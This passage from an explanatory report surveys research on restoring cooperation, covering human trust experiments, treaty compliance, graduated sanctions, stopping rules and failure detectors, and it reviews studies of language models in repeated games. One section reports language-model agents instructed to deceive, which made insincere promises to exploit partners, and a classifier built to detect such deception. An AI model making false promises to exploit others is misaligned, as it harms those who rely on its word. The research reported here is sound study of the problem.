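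FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. It succeeded, meaning the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as in the original study.

### When players can see what their partners intended

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, repeated the experiment with one change. The computer still reversed one choice in eight, but subjects now saw what their partner had intended as well as the resulting move. The table gives the rate of cooperation over all rounds.

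| Benefit to partner | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing subjects their partner's intentions brought cooperation back to about the level it reached without errors. When a partner's intention and move differed, subjects responded to the intention 82 per cent of the time. They also used simpler strategies when intentions were visible. Between 74 and 81 per cent of cooperative strategies then depended on at most the previous round, compared with 43 per cent when intentions were hidden. This suggests that people look further back partly to work out what their partner meant.

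Some subjects also considered outcomes, in ways that depended on the stakes. When the benefit was 8, about 19 per cent overlooked an intended defection that accidentally came out as cooperation. About 15 per cent held accidental defections against their partner when the benefit was 3. Rand and colleagues suggest that these subjects may have disliked falling behind, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first.

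With a benefit of 3, constant defection was the best strategy when intentions were hidden, but tit-for-tat based on intentions did better than constant defection when intentions were visible. Knowing a partner's intentions can therefore make cooperation worthwhile when guessing them would not. All the sessions with hidden intentions came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign subjects to the two conditions, which weakens the comparison.

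Outside a laboratory, agents usually have to rely on what a partner says it intended. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let subjects state their intended move in games with errors in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*. Most messages were honest, although most subjects lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high and reduced it when they were low. An apology is thus most useful between partners who already have good reason to keep cooperating.

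### Judging strangers by a few past actions

All these rules assume that the same two players meet repeatedly. An agent choosing a new partner may know only a few things that the partner did to others. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) analyses a large population of players who meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Before acting, each player sees a small random sample of the partner's past actions. A few players are "committed", meaning they follow a fixed pattern whether or not it benefits them. Even a small share of committed players causes several mechanisms that earlier theorists had proposed for sustaining cooperation among strangers to fail.

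Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can survive if two conditions hold. Players must see at least two past actions, and defecting must bring a larger gain against a defector than against a cooperator. The players then follow this rule:

- Cooperate with a partner whose sample contains no defections.
- Defect against a partner with two or more.
- After exactly one, defect with a certain probability between 0 and 1.

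The probability in the last case has to balance two effects. A player who sees one defection expects some risk of exploitation and is tempted to defect, but defecting damages the player's own record. That damage would be great enough to make players cooperate even with a suspicious partner if everyone always punished a single defection, and too small to deter defection if nobody did.

The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet the second condition. Defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so players have the most reason to defect against partners with clean records. A constant defector therefore gets better treatment than a cooperator, and constant defection by everyone becomes the only stable outcome, however many past actions players see. For the rule to work with the other three payoffs unchanged, the temptation payoff would have to drop from 5 to below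 4.

More information doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If players also see what their partner's past opponents did, cooperation instead requires the gain from exploiting a cooperator to be less than half of the cooperator's loss. With the usual payoffs, the gain is 2 and half the loss is 1.5, so cooperation still fails.

Showing players only how their partner treated people who cooperated does work in every prisoner's dilemma. Retaliation against a defector then doesn't appear on a player's record, so players can punish defectors and still keep a good reputation. A team of AI agents could apply this by logging the files that an agent withheld from cooperative teammates but not those it withheld from defectors. But someone would first have to decide which teammates were defectors, and the model takes that information as given.

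### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. One of its partners defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, and rewording the prompt made little difference. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 started to cooperate again. People had responded similarly to the same information.

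GPT-4's harshness was not necessarily an error. The prompt gave the number of rounds, which makes constant defection the equilibrium. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. But GPT-4 also failed to adjust when they varied the chance of another round, so it probably wasn't calculating the value of future rounds.

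Newer models can be just as quick to retaliate. In *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways to sustain cooperation among language models, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against players who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no history, which is hard to explain as reciprocity. If such agents mistook one lost message for a defection, they would probably start retaliating against each other repeatedly.

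Models cooperated a great deal in other tests. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and let the models exchange messages without telling them how long the game would last. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through all 15 rounds. With so few defections, such games provide little evidence of whether the models would forgive one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between providers and between model generations, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

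Language models also introduce noise themselves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared each model's moves with the standard strategy they most resembled. The moves departed from that strategy in 7 to 21 per cent of rounds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano near the top of the range. Some of these departures may be deliberate, following strategies that the paper did not include in its comparison. If they were all mistakes, an error rate of 20 per cent, near the top of the range, would reduce the average payoff of two generous tit-for-tat players to about 2.56 per round.

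*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that a longer memory can erode cooperation among language models, although it might seem to help an agent recognise an isolated mistake. But when Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout answered without reasoning first, they cooperated in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma, whether they saw none of the earlier rounds or 80 of them.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tests the effect of mistakes most directly. Copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small model from 2025, played for 30 rounds while the software reversed 10 per cent of their moves. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, as in the tit-for-tat example, until both concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again and defected for the rest of the game.

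Agents with no special instructions became more forgiving when they could exchange messages. Their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 to 22 per cent. They almost always kept a promise to cooperate, so a partner could treat an occasional defection as a mistake. Agents instructed to deceive used the same messages to reassure their victims, and broke 84 per cent of their promises.

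The deception did more damage when the victims could not respond to the deceiver alone. In the two-player game, the victim could stop cooperating with the deceiver, but in a four-player game with a shared resource, the others could not withhold the benefits from just one member. With messages allowed in the four-player game, the deceiver's earnings rose from 3.76 to 7.13 per round, while those of each of the three well-meaning agents fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

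Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tried to detect the deceivers' intentions. The words in an agent's private reasoning did not reveal whether it meant to keep a promise, but a classifier trained on the model's internal activity perfectly separated sincere promises from insincere ones. However, the classifier read that activity as the agent declared its move, when the model may simply have been representing the word it was about to produce. Also, only 25 of the 1,261 promises came from agents that meant to keep them. To give AI agents the advantage that Rand's subjects had, a detector would need to show whether a defection was intended even when the agent's declared choice is hidden or false.

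## What restores cooperation, and does it depend on the cause?

Forgiving a failure gives an agent another chance but does not remove whatever made it fail. Restoring cooperation can require both that the agent start doing its part and that the others become willing to rely on it again. For example, a teammate may finally get permission to share its file after the others have stopped asking for it, or may win back their trust with a good apology and still withhold the next file. Help, penalties and better terms mainly affect what the agent does, while apologies, denials and promises mainly affect what others believe about it.

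### Apologies, denials and promises

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether the best response to an accusation depends on the kind of failure. They showed 200 students a video of a job interview in which the recruiter confronts an accountant who has been accused of filing a tax return that understated a client's income at her last job. In some versions the accusation was that she didn't know the tax rules, and in others that she did it on purpose. She either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The students rated her on scales from 1 to 7.

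| Alleged reason | Her response | Her integrity | Willingness to hire her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Lack of knowledge | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Deliberate | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Deliberate | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

Apology worked better than denial when people were accused of incompetence, but denial worked better when they were accused of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain the difference by how people interpret a single event. Competent people sometimes do badly, so people infer little about someone's skill from one admitted mistake. But they assume that only a dishonest person would cheat, so they give one admitted deception a lot of weight, and later honesty does little to offset it.

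Neither the apology nor the denial repaired the damage completely. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation of incompetence cut willingness to hire from 5.28 to 3.26, and the accusation of dishonesty cut it from 4.84 to 2.00. Relative to those losses, an apology recovered about 64 per cent after the accusation of incompetence, and a denial recovered about 86 per cent after the accusation of dishonesty. These percentages are rough because different students supplied the two sets of ratings.

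A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling on whether the accountant was guilty. When the ruling confirmed that she had cheated, willingness to hire her was 4.07 after an apology and 2.82 after a denial. When it cleared her, willingness was 4.38 after an apology and 5.67 after a denial. Denial therefore helps a real defector only until someone confirms the defection. Surprisingly, the students rated a proven cheat's integrity about the same whether she had confessed (2.63) or lied about it (2.72).

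*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which silence was a poor response to both kinds of accusation. Like an apology, it fails to dispel suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the accused will do better. Fuoli et al. describe the advantage of denial after breaches of integrity as a consistent experimental finding, but the studies they cite for it come from one overlapping group of researchers. The students were also judging a stranger who had done them no harm. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on social dilemmas in which apology restored cooperation better than denial after short dealings, but denial worked better after longer ones.

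The accountant's apology included an assurance about the future, so it is unclear whether the regret or the assurance made it effective. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) separated the two in a game with real money. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The 262 participants thought they were playing with another person, but the partner's choices were scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five.

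Half the participants also received false promises before the first two rounds that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to always return $9, an apology, both or neither. The table shows, in percentage points, how the earlier lies and each later message changed the chance that a participant passed the money.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
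| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |
| Promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Lies, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |

When the partner had not lied earlier, a promise restored trust quickly, but good behaviour alone had restored nearly as much by round 6. The apology made no significant difference. When the partner had lied, a new promise had little immediate effect, and trust recovered much less. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that lying lowered the long-run chance of passing by 37 percentage points. They got that figure by extending a fitted curve beyond the rounds anyone played, and four rounds of recovery are too few to support their conclusion that trust "never fully recovers" from deception.

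The partner took the same money from everyone, so the lies changed only what participants could infer about why it did so. A partner that silently returns nothing might have misjudged the game, but one that promises $12 and returns nothing almost certainly planned to keep the money. The design also made recovery easier than it often is, because participants who kept their $6 still learned what the partner would have returned. Outside the laboratory, an agent that stops sending files to a teammate may never find out that the teammate has reformed.

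### Does an apology have to cost anything?

A defector can apologise as easily as anyone else if the apology requires no sacrifice. Suppose that winning back the team is worth 10 points to a reliable teammate, but only 4 to an exploiter, because the team will soon catch it again. If making amends means giving up 6 points, the reliable teammate will do it and the exploiter won't, so the team can tell which one it is dealing with. If it means giving up only 2, both will do it, and the team can't tell them apart.

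People judge costly apologies to be more sincere. *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?* (2012) reports this result in all seven countries studied, from participants who imagined that a friend had wronged them. The cost of an apology is less strongly associated with forgiveness. In *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, Ohtsubo and Higuchi could not reproduce earlier signs that a costly apology wins more forgiveness only when the harm was not an accident. In a review of related work, Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) note that an offer to "make it up" to the victim predicted forgiveness better than six other responses, including admissions of fault. They also cite an economic game in which an apology accompanying an unfair offer provoked retaliation.

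The largest test, *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019), followed 1.5 million American Uber riders whose trips had arrived much later than the app predicted, usually by more than 10 to 15 minutes. Some of the researchers worked for Uber at the time. An hour after the trip, riders received one of three kinds of apology by email or no apology, each with or without a $5 coupon. The control group received neither an apology nor a coupon.

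Halperin and colleagues adjusted for riders' histories, city and time of travel, and found that a coupon raised spending over the next week by about 1.5 per cent after subtracting its cost. The basic apology alone raised it by 0.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. Eight weeks later, riders who had received only an apology with a commitment to do better were spending about 1.6 per cent less than the control group. The researchers conclude that money is more effective than an apology.

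The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Unadjusted average spending in the first week was $45.42 in the control group, $45.74 with a coupon alone, $45.75 with an apology alone and $45.65 with both. The coupon's advantage appears mainly in the adjusted figures and in the share of riders who took another trip, which rose from 67.4 to 68.0 per cent. Adding the basic apology to the coupon did not increase its effect in the first week. The study therefore shows that compensation helps a little, but it does not show that the expense makes the apology believable. That idea gets some support from the finding that a coupon sent straight after a late trip worked better than one sent at an unrelated time, perhaps because riders saw it as amends.

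Halperin and colleagues estimate that a very late trip cuts a rider's later spending by 5 to 10 per cent, and even the best response recovered only part of that loss. A first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2 per cent, a second had no clear effect, and a third reduced it. The researchers suggest that an apology implies a promise to improve, so each new failure also breaks a promise.

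The cause of the delay may have mattered too. Apologies worked least well after moderately late trips, as Halperin and colleagues had predicted. They reasoned that riders can attribute a slight delay to chance and an extreme one to weather or traffic, so the company looks most at fault for a moderate delay.

### Helping states that could not comply

If an agent is unable to cooperate, an apology without help won't change that. The best-known case of a group of states saying in advance that they might be unable to comply with a treaty is from the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. The treaty required industrialised countries to stop producing and using new CFCs, which are found in refrigerators and aerosols, by January 1996, with a few exemptions. In 1995, Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland warned the other parties that they might miss the deadline because of economic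 difficulties. Russia asked for more time.

The parties responded to Russia's request by asking for complete data on its production and trade, and for a detailed plan to phase the chemicals out. They supported international funding for the phase-out, but made it conditional on progress on these requests. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, released money only after the treaty's compliance committee was satisfied. The parties also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over Russia's objection. Donor governments later paid through the World Bank to close the Russian factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, five years late.

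These conditions suited a case in which nobody could be sure of the cause. Inability played a part, because the collapse of the Soviet economy had left Russia short of money to convert its factories. But smugglers were selling cheap CFCs in Western countries in the mid-1990s, and many of the CFCs appeared to come from Russia, so somebody was profiting from the delay. Money for new equipment helped with the shortage of funds, and the export limits addressed the smuggling. The reports let the other parties see whether their money was changing anything.

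The outcome fits the view that help works when the obstacle is inability, but a single case can't prove it. Russian industry shrank drastically in the 1990s, which reduced the use of CFCs without any help from the treaty. No similar country went without assistance or received it without conditions, so we can't tell how much the assistance or the conditions contributed. The case does show that a state can admit it will miss a target, accept supervision and eventually comply without being expelled, though Russia might have been able to comply in less than five years.

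### Small penalties first

The obvious remedy for defection is a penalty. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom compared long-lived arrangements for sharing natural resources, including irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines, meadows in Switzerland and village forests in Japan, and found that most used graduated sanctions. First offenders received small penalties, and penalties rose with the seriousness of the breach and the offender's record. The enforcers were often users of the resource or answerable to them.

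Suppose a household gains 10 each time it takes water out of turn, and its neighbours always notice. They charge 2 for the first breach, 10 for the second and 40 for the third. A household that steals three times gains 30 and pays 52, while one that misreads the schedule once pays only 2. A flat fine that took the same total from the persistent thief would be about 17 per breach, so the honest household would pay more than eight times as much for its mistake. But with the rising fines, a household can steal twice, pay 12 and leave with a profit of 8, so graduated sanctions suit communities whose members expect to stay.

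Ostrom thought that a small first penalty works partly by giving information. It reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that neighbours catch people who break it, which reassures conditional cooperators that they are not being exploited. She also warned that a large fine on someone in unusual difficulty may make that person resentful and less willing to follow the rules later. In one Japanese village, many households entered the common land before the official opening day to cut poles for their vegetables, because they feared losing the crop if they waited. They settled the matter with a donation to the village school.

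As with the enforcement pyramid, rising penalties don't help someone who cannot comply. Local monitors have an advantage here because they often know whether a neighbour is greedy or ill. The main weakness of the evidence is that Ostrom began with arrangements that had lasted, some of them for centuries. She also examined failed and fragile ones and found that they lacked several of the features the lasting ones shared. But graduated sanctions usually appeared alongside other features, such as clear boundaries and rules that users could change, so we can't isolate their effect from her cases.

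### Changing the game

Another way to address defection is to change the situation so that self-interested agents do best by cooperating. *CoopEval* compares four mechanisms for doing this, using six language models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The models were each told to maximise their own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense. They also played the stag hunt for comparison.

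- Under **repetition**, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
- Under **reputation**, players change partners every round but see a record of the new partner's recent games. A fuller version also shows what that partner's earlier partners had done, and so on.
- Under **mediation**, a player may hand its decision to a mediator, whose plan everyone knows in advance. The mediator's choice depends on who else has delegated.
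- Under **contracts**, players agree on payments between themselves that depend on what each one does.

For the last two mechanisms, the models proposed mediators or contracts and voted on them. The table gives average scores over the four games other than the stag hunt. A score of 0 is the payoff if everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

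| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Contracts helped most, although scores vary enough between games that the order of the top three is uncertain. Yadav and colleagues tested a bonus for sharing that works on a similar principle, but the experimenters supplied the money. The contracts here only transferred payoffs between players, so the improvement had to come from better choices.

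The gains were uneven. Under contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. A mechanism can therefore raise the total payoff and still leave a generous agent open to exploitation.

Selection raised the scores by making models that handled a mechanism badly rarer, not by changing any model's behaviour. The remaining models cooperated almost all the time. This is useful for designing a market in which users can switch to better agents, but less helpful to a team that has to restore cooperation with the agents it already has. The games also began with no earlier betrayal to overcome, so they show how well mechanisms prevent defection, not how well they repair a damaged relationship.

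### Why agents may miss a cooperative equilibrium

*CoopEval* proves that if a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player prefers, then mediation and contracts each create an equilibrium with the better payoffs. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation do too, if play is likely enough to continue. The gap between the mechanisms is therefore surprising, because the fuller form of reputation achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain.

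One reason is that the mechanisms add a cooperative equilibrium but don't remove the one in which both players defect. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating brings 3 and defecting brings 1. If the partner doesn't delegate, both choices bring the same payoff, because the mediator also defects. A player therefore loses nothing by delegating. But if neither expects the other to delegate, neither expects to gain by delegating, and both may go on defecting. Players who expect each other to reject every contract may go on defecting for a similar reason.

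Some models also failed to use an equilibrium they had found. GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 under mediation, and in some cases it identified delegating as the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". This looks more like inability than defection, because the model gained nothing by it. Better incentives are unlikely to help an agent that identifies the best choice but doesn't make it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also had trouble with the stag hunt under contracts, although a player in that game gains nothing by exploiting a partner who cooperates.

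Reputation requires more interpretation than the other mechanisms. A partner that defected last week may have been exploiting someone or punishing an exploiter, and the models mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58 per cent of their reasoning under this mechanism. Tewolde, who led the study, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts do well because they state the new incentives openly, whereas an agent has to work out what a long history means. Tewolde also points out that the models had no way to agree on a norm for judging past behaviour, so a different design might do much better.

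People who agree about what an agent did may still disagree about what it will do next. *When Might Forgiveness Help Solve Social Dilemmas?* (Sell, Constantin and Murphy, 2021) argues that a reputation belongs to a particular domain, and that observers decide how far to extend it. A teammate that failed to deliver code on time may still share files reliably. If its record mixes the two, other agents could be discouraged from giving it work it can do.

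### Bringing in an agent that refuses

An agent that refuses because an arrangement would leave it worse off needs different terms. In a simple example from *CoopEval*, one player gets 1 by staying out and 0 by joining in, and the other gets up to 10 if the first joins. No apology or reassurance should persuade the first player, since it has understood its position correctly. If the second player commits to paying the first 5, both can end up with 5. Any payment between 1 and 10 would leave both better off, so they may fail to agree on the amount.

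An agent that refuses because it expects exploitation needs a guarantee, though a good guarantee may never need to be enforced. In *CoopEval*'s trust game, each player gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares the returns. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing, so a cautious first player does not invest. If a contract makes the second player hand over 11 for keeping the returns, it is left with 9 and does better by sharing, so the first player can invest safely. The models had difficulty designing such contracts. Claude's proposals for this game would have made cooperation an equilibrium 83 per cent of the time, and those of the other models between 50 and 67 per cent.

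A guarantee needs someone to enforce it, which teams and firms can often arrange more easily than states. A guarantee can also slow the growth of trust. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had used binding contracts attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract rather than to the partner. They had learned little about what the partner would do without one.

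China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, objecting that they would have to pay to replace chemicals that rich countries had used freely for decades. The original text already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990, the parties also set up a fund to cover the added costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if further developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

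The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. This penalty for refusing may have made the offer of money more attractive, so we can't conclude that payment succeeded where pressure would have failed. Payment also has a drawback, because once agents learn that holding out brings better terms, some that would have joined anyway will start to refuse.

Penalties can harden a refusal. If joining would leave an agent worse off by 1, and a penalty means refusing would leave it worse off by 3, it will join, but it has good reason to do as little as possible and leave when it can. And if it refused because it distrusted the others, their threat may confirm its suspicion. Kagan and Scholz gave a similar warning about heavy fines on firms with reasonable complaints. But the treaty's trade restrictions suggest that a penalty can sometimes help when the terms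 improve too.

The evidence on refusal is thinner than on defection or inability. The two contract examples are calculations, and *CoopEval* did not identify which agents declined an arrangement because of its terms. A direct test would give some agents a reason to object to an arrangement, others a temptation to exploit it and others a task they could not do, then randomly assign the remedies within each group. None of the studies described here did this, so the case for matching the remedy to the cause combines separate findings about apologies, treaties, shared resources and games.

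## How long should one keep trying, and what should follow?

Attempts to restore cooperation take time and other resources, and some partners will never cooperate whatever the others do. An agent should keep trying only while the expected benefit of the next attempt outweighs the resources it would use. Each failure lowers that expected benefit, because it is evidence that the partner will never cooperate.

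### A stopping rule

A partner is recoverable if some attempt could restore its cooperation. A partner has probability *p* of being recoverable, and each attempt with a recoverable partner succeeds with probability *q*. Each attempt lowers the agent's utility by *c*, and success raises it by *V* relative to giving up.

An unrecoverable partner fails to respond every time, while a recoverable one does so with probability 1 − *q*. By Bayes' rule, each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the partner is recoverable by 1 − *q*. After *n* failures, the odds are

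p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the updated probability, pₙ. The agent should try again as long as

pₙ × q × V > c.

The agent needs to consider only the next attempt. Since pₙ falls with every failure, once an attempt isn't worth making, no later attempt will be either.

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.3, *V* is 20 and *c* is 1.

| Failures so far | Odds | Probability that the partner is recoverable | Value of the next attempt |
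|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

The agent should make six attempts and then stop. This plan restores cooperation 53 per cent of the time and has an average net payoff of 6.4, compared with 5.4 for stopping after three attempts and 5.7 for stopping after ten. The agent will wrongly abandon about 12 per cent of recoverable partners because they will not respond to any of the six attempts, but the expected benefit of finding them is too small to justify trying longer.

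Higher stakes justify more attempts, but not many more. If success were worth 100 instead of 20, the agent should make eleven attempts. If a good alternative partner is available, it may not be worth trying at all. Suppose success is worth 20, but another teammate could supply the same file for a net gain of 15. Regaining the first teammate's cooperation would then add only 5, and the first attempt would be worth 0.9, too little to justify making it. The agent should ignore the resources it has already used on failed attempts.

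A better method doesn't always justify more attempts either. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should make four attempts if *q* is 0.1, seven if it is 0.2 and four if it is 0.6. The agent should stop sooner when *q* is low because each attempt achieves little, and when *q* is high because a few failures are strong evidence that the partner is unrecoverable.

### How the cause changes the numbers

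The chance of success and the cost of an attempt depend on why the partner isn't cooperating. The figures for *q* and *c* below are invented, and every row uses *p* = 0.6 and *V* = 20.

| Cause | What each attempt involves | *q* | *c* | Attempts before stopping | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The help that the partner seems to need | 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 55% |
| Refusal | A different offer each time | 0.4 | 1 | 5 | 55% |
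| Defection | Another chance to cooperate | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 31% |

The agent tries only twice to help an incapable partner because the right help usually works quickly. After two failures, the agent has probably misjudged what the partner lacks. It also tries only twice with a defector, because each new chance to cooperate is also a chance to exploit the agent. It can make more offers to a refuser because it loses little by making them, and each one can address a different objection.

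An agent that doesn't know why a teammate failed to cooperate may do better to try a different remedy than to give up. Suppose it again starts with probabilities of 0.3 for defection, 0.2 for refusal and 0.5 for inability, and that help works on 70 per cent of incapable teammates and on nobody else. If help fails once, the probabilities become 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. Under the invented payoffs used earlier to compare responses, helping again would lose 0.3 on average, penalising would gain 0.7 and renegotiating would gain 2.0, so the agent should now renegotiate.

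### Repeating the same attempt

The stopping rule treats each failure as independent evidence, but repeated attempts can all fail for the same reason, like the unanswered requests to a broken inbox. Suppose that half of all recoverable teammates never see messages sent to the team inbox, while the other half respond to each message 60 per cent of the time. The first message succeeds with 30 per cent of recoverable teammates, so it is worth 3.6, as before. But a second is worth 1.8 and a third only 0.8, so the agent should stop after two failures.

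The agent should not yet give up on the teammate, which still has a 47 per cent chance of being recoverable. Trying a different method that works on 30 per cent of all recoverable teammates, whether or not they read the inbox, is worth 2.8. When failures share a cause, the agent should drop a failing method sooner but keep trying other methods on the teammate for longer.

The rule also fails when attempts build on one another. Suppose a teammate needs two training sessions, each costing 1. The first never produces a usable file, and the second does so half the time if the teammate is recoverable. An agent that looks only one attempt ahead would reject the first session because it brings no benefit by itself. But the two sessions cost at most 2 in total and bring an average benefit of 6, so the agent should evaluate them together. It can still stop early if the teammate shows no progress after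 the first session.

Circumstances may also change while the agent waits. After six failures in the main example, the probability that the partner is recoverable is 0.15. If 5 per cent of unrecoverable partners become recoverable each week, perhaps because they get a new budget or manager, and none change the other way, the probability rises to 0.19 after a week. Another attempt is then worth 1.2, which is enough to justify making it. An agent that stops trying should therefore often wait for circumstances to change, especially when the obstacle was a temporary lack of resources.

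### Crashed or only slow?

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in which motives play no part. Processes, which are programs running on different machines, often have to agree on something, such as whether to record a bank transfer. In an asynchronous system, messages and computing steps can take any length of time, so a process waiting for a reply can't tell whether the other process has crashed or is only very slow.

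In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in such a system if even one process might crash without warning. Suppose the processes must choose 0 or 1, and call the system undecided while both results are still possible. The proof has two steps.

- Some starting state is undecided. Otherwise there would be two starting states that differ only in one process's input, one certain to lead to 0 and the other to 1. If that process crashed immediately, the remaining processes could not tell the two states apart, so they would reach the same result in both, which is a contradiction.
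- From any undecided state, the network can time the delivery of any waiting message so that the system is still undecided afterwards. An unlucky order of deliveries can therefore postpone the decision forever.

The proof constructs an endless run in which every message arrives and no process crashes. The mere possibility of a crash rules out a guarantee of agreement, because the other processes can neither wait indefinitely for a silent process nor safely go on without it. Fischer and colleagues point out that agreement is still possible in practice if designers make realistic assumptions about timing or accept a procedure that reaches agreement with probability 1.

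If the network sometimes loses messages, a sender can reach a working machine by repeating its message until it receives an acknowledgement. But if the other machine has crashed, the sender will keep repeating it forever. Aguilera, Chen and Toueg (1997) prove in *Heartbeat* that, without some other source of information about crashes, no procedure can guarantee both that the message reaches a working machine and that the sender eventually stops.

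They propose that each machine regularly send a short "I am alive" message, called a heartbeat, and that its neighbours count the heartbeats they receive. A sender can then repeat its message only when its count for the other machine has risen. A crashed machine's count eventually stops rising, so the sender stops repeating its message. The heartbeats continue indefinitely, but many programs can share them. Similarly, the agent waiting for a file could ask again only after a sign that its teammate is active, such as a message to someone else.

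### Waiting longer after a false alarm

Most systems use a time limit to decide when to suspect a crash. Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) analyses failure detectors, which are programs that keep a list of suspected processes and may be wrong. If no heartbeat message arrives from a process within the time limit, the detector adds the process to its list. If one arrives later, the detector removes the process and lengthens that process's time limit.

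Suppose the limit starts at one second and grows by one second after each false alarm, and that the longest gap between heartbeats is 4.5 seconds. The detector can raise at most four false alarms about this process before the limit reaches five seconds. After that it raises none, but it takes five seconds to detect a real crash. The method works if delays eventually stay below some bound, even an unknown one. In a fully asynchronous system, delays may keep growing, so the false alarms may never end.

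A designer has to balance detecting crashes quickly against avoiding false alarms, and Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, measure detectors on both. The right balance depends on what happens to a suspect. In the systems that Chandra and Toueg design, a suspected process keeps its full role, so a false alarm can delay a decision but can't cause a wrong one. The older Isis system removed suspected processes from their groups, in effect forcing any that were still working to crash, so its suspicions always turned out to be correct. Isis had to keep such mistakes rare, so it waited much longer before suspecting a process, more than ten seconds in the version that Chandra and Toueg describe.

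### Retries and trial requests

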